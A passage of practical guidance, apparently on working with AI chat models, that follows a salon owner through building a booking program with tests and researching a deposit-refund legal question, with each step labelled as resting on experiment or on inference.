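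4. The model writes the program along with tests for a Monday booking and for two back-to-back appointments, compared in both orders. The owner checks that the tests match the request. The software runs them after every change and returns any errors to the model. *Basis: experiment for returning failures to the model. Inference for the owner's review of the tests.*

5. A week later, the owner asks for weekly bookings, and an old test shows that a series can now include a Monday. The model gets the test output and one attempt at a repair. If that fails, the owner goes back to the last version that passed and starts a new conversation with the request, the files and the failed test. *Basis: experiment for the low success of second repairs, though harder faults explain part of it. Inference for keeping the old tests and for restarting with the same files.*

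The legal question is about a deposit the owner took last year, before building the program. The client cancelled two days ahead and wants the money back.

1. The owner gives the country or state, the date of the booking, the cancellation terms and the question in one message. A separate conversation is tidier but may not be necessary, since two unrelated tasks beforehand didn't lower o4-mini's score on code. *Basis: inference, because none of the experiments with sharded conversations covered law.*

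2. The model searches the web and cites a source for each claim. The owner asks it to point out anything for which it finds no source. *Basis: mixed experimental results for search, which lowered the rate of faulty legal claims for Claude Opus 4.5 but not for GPT-5.2. Inference for the added request.*

3. The owner opens every source and checks that the law was in force on the date of the booking and that the passage supports the claim. *Basis: experiment for the need to check, since about a third of both models' legal claims failed even with search. Inference for how many errors a salon owner would catch.*

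4. One ruling turns out to concern a hotel, and its reasoning depends on a rule specific to hotels. The owner pastes in the passage instead of writing "that's wrong". *Basis: experiment for giving the correct information, but in planning tasks. Inference for law.*

5. The owner wants to know how courts have treated short-notice cancellations. They ask in a new conversation that includes only the claims they have confirmed, so that the hotel ruling can't come back. *Basis: inference, supported by the finding that models sometimes cite the same false reference again.*

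6. The sources disagree about whether two days counts as short notice. The owner takes the question and the confirmed sources to a lawyer, because asking the model to check its answer again would add no new information. *Basis: inference from the weak results of self-review on questions that a model can't check.*
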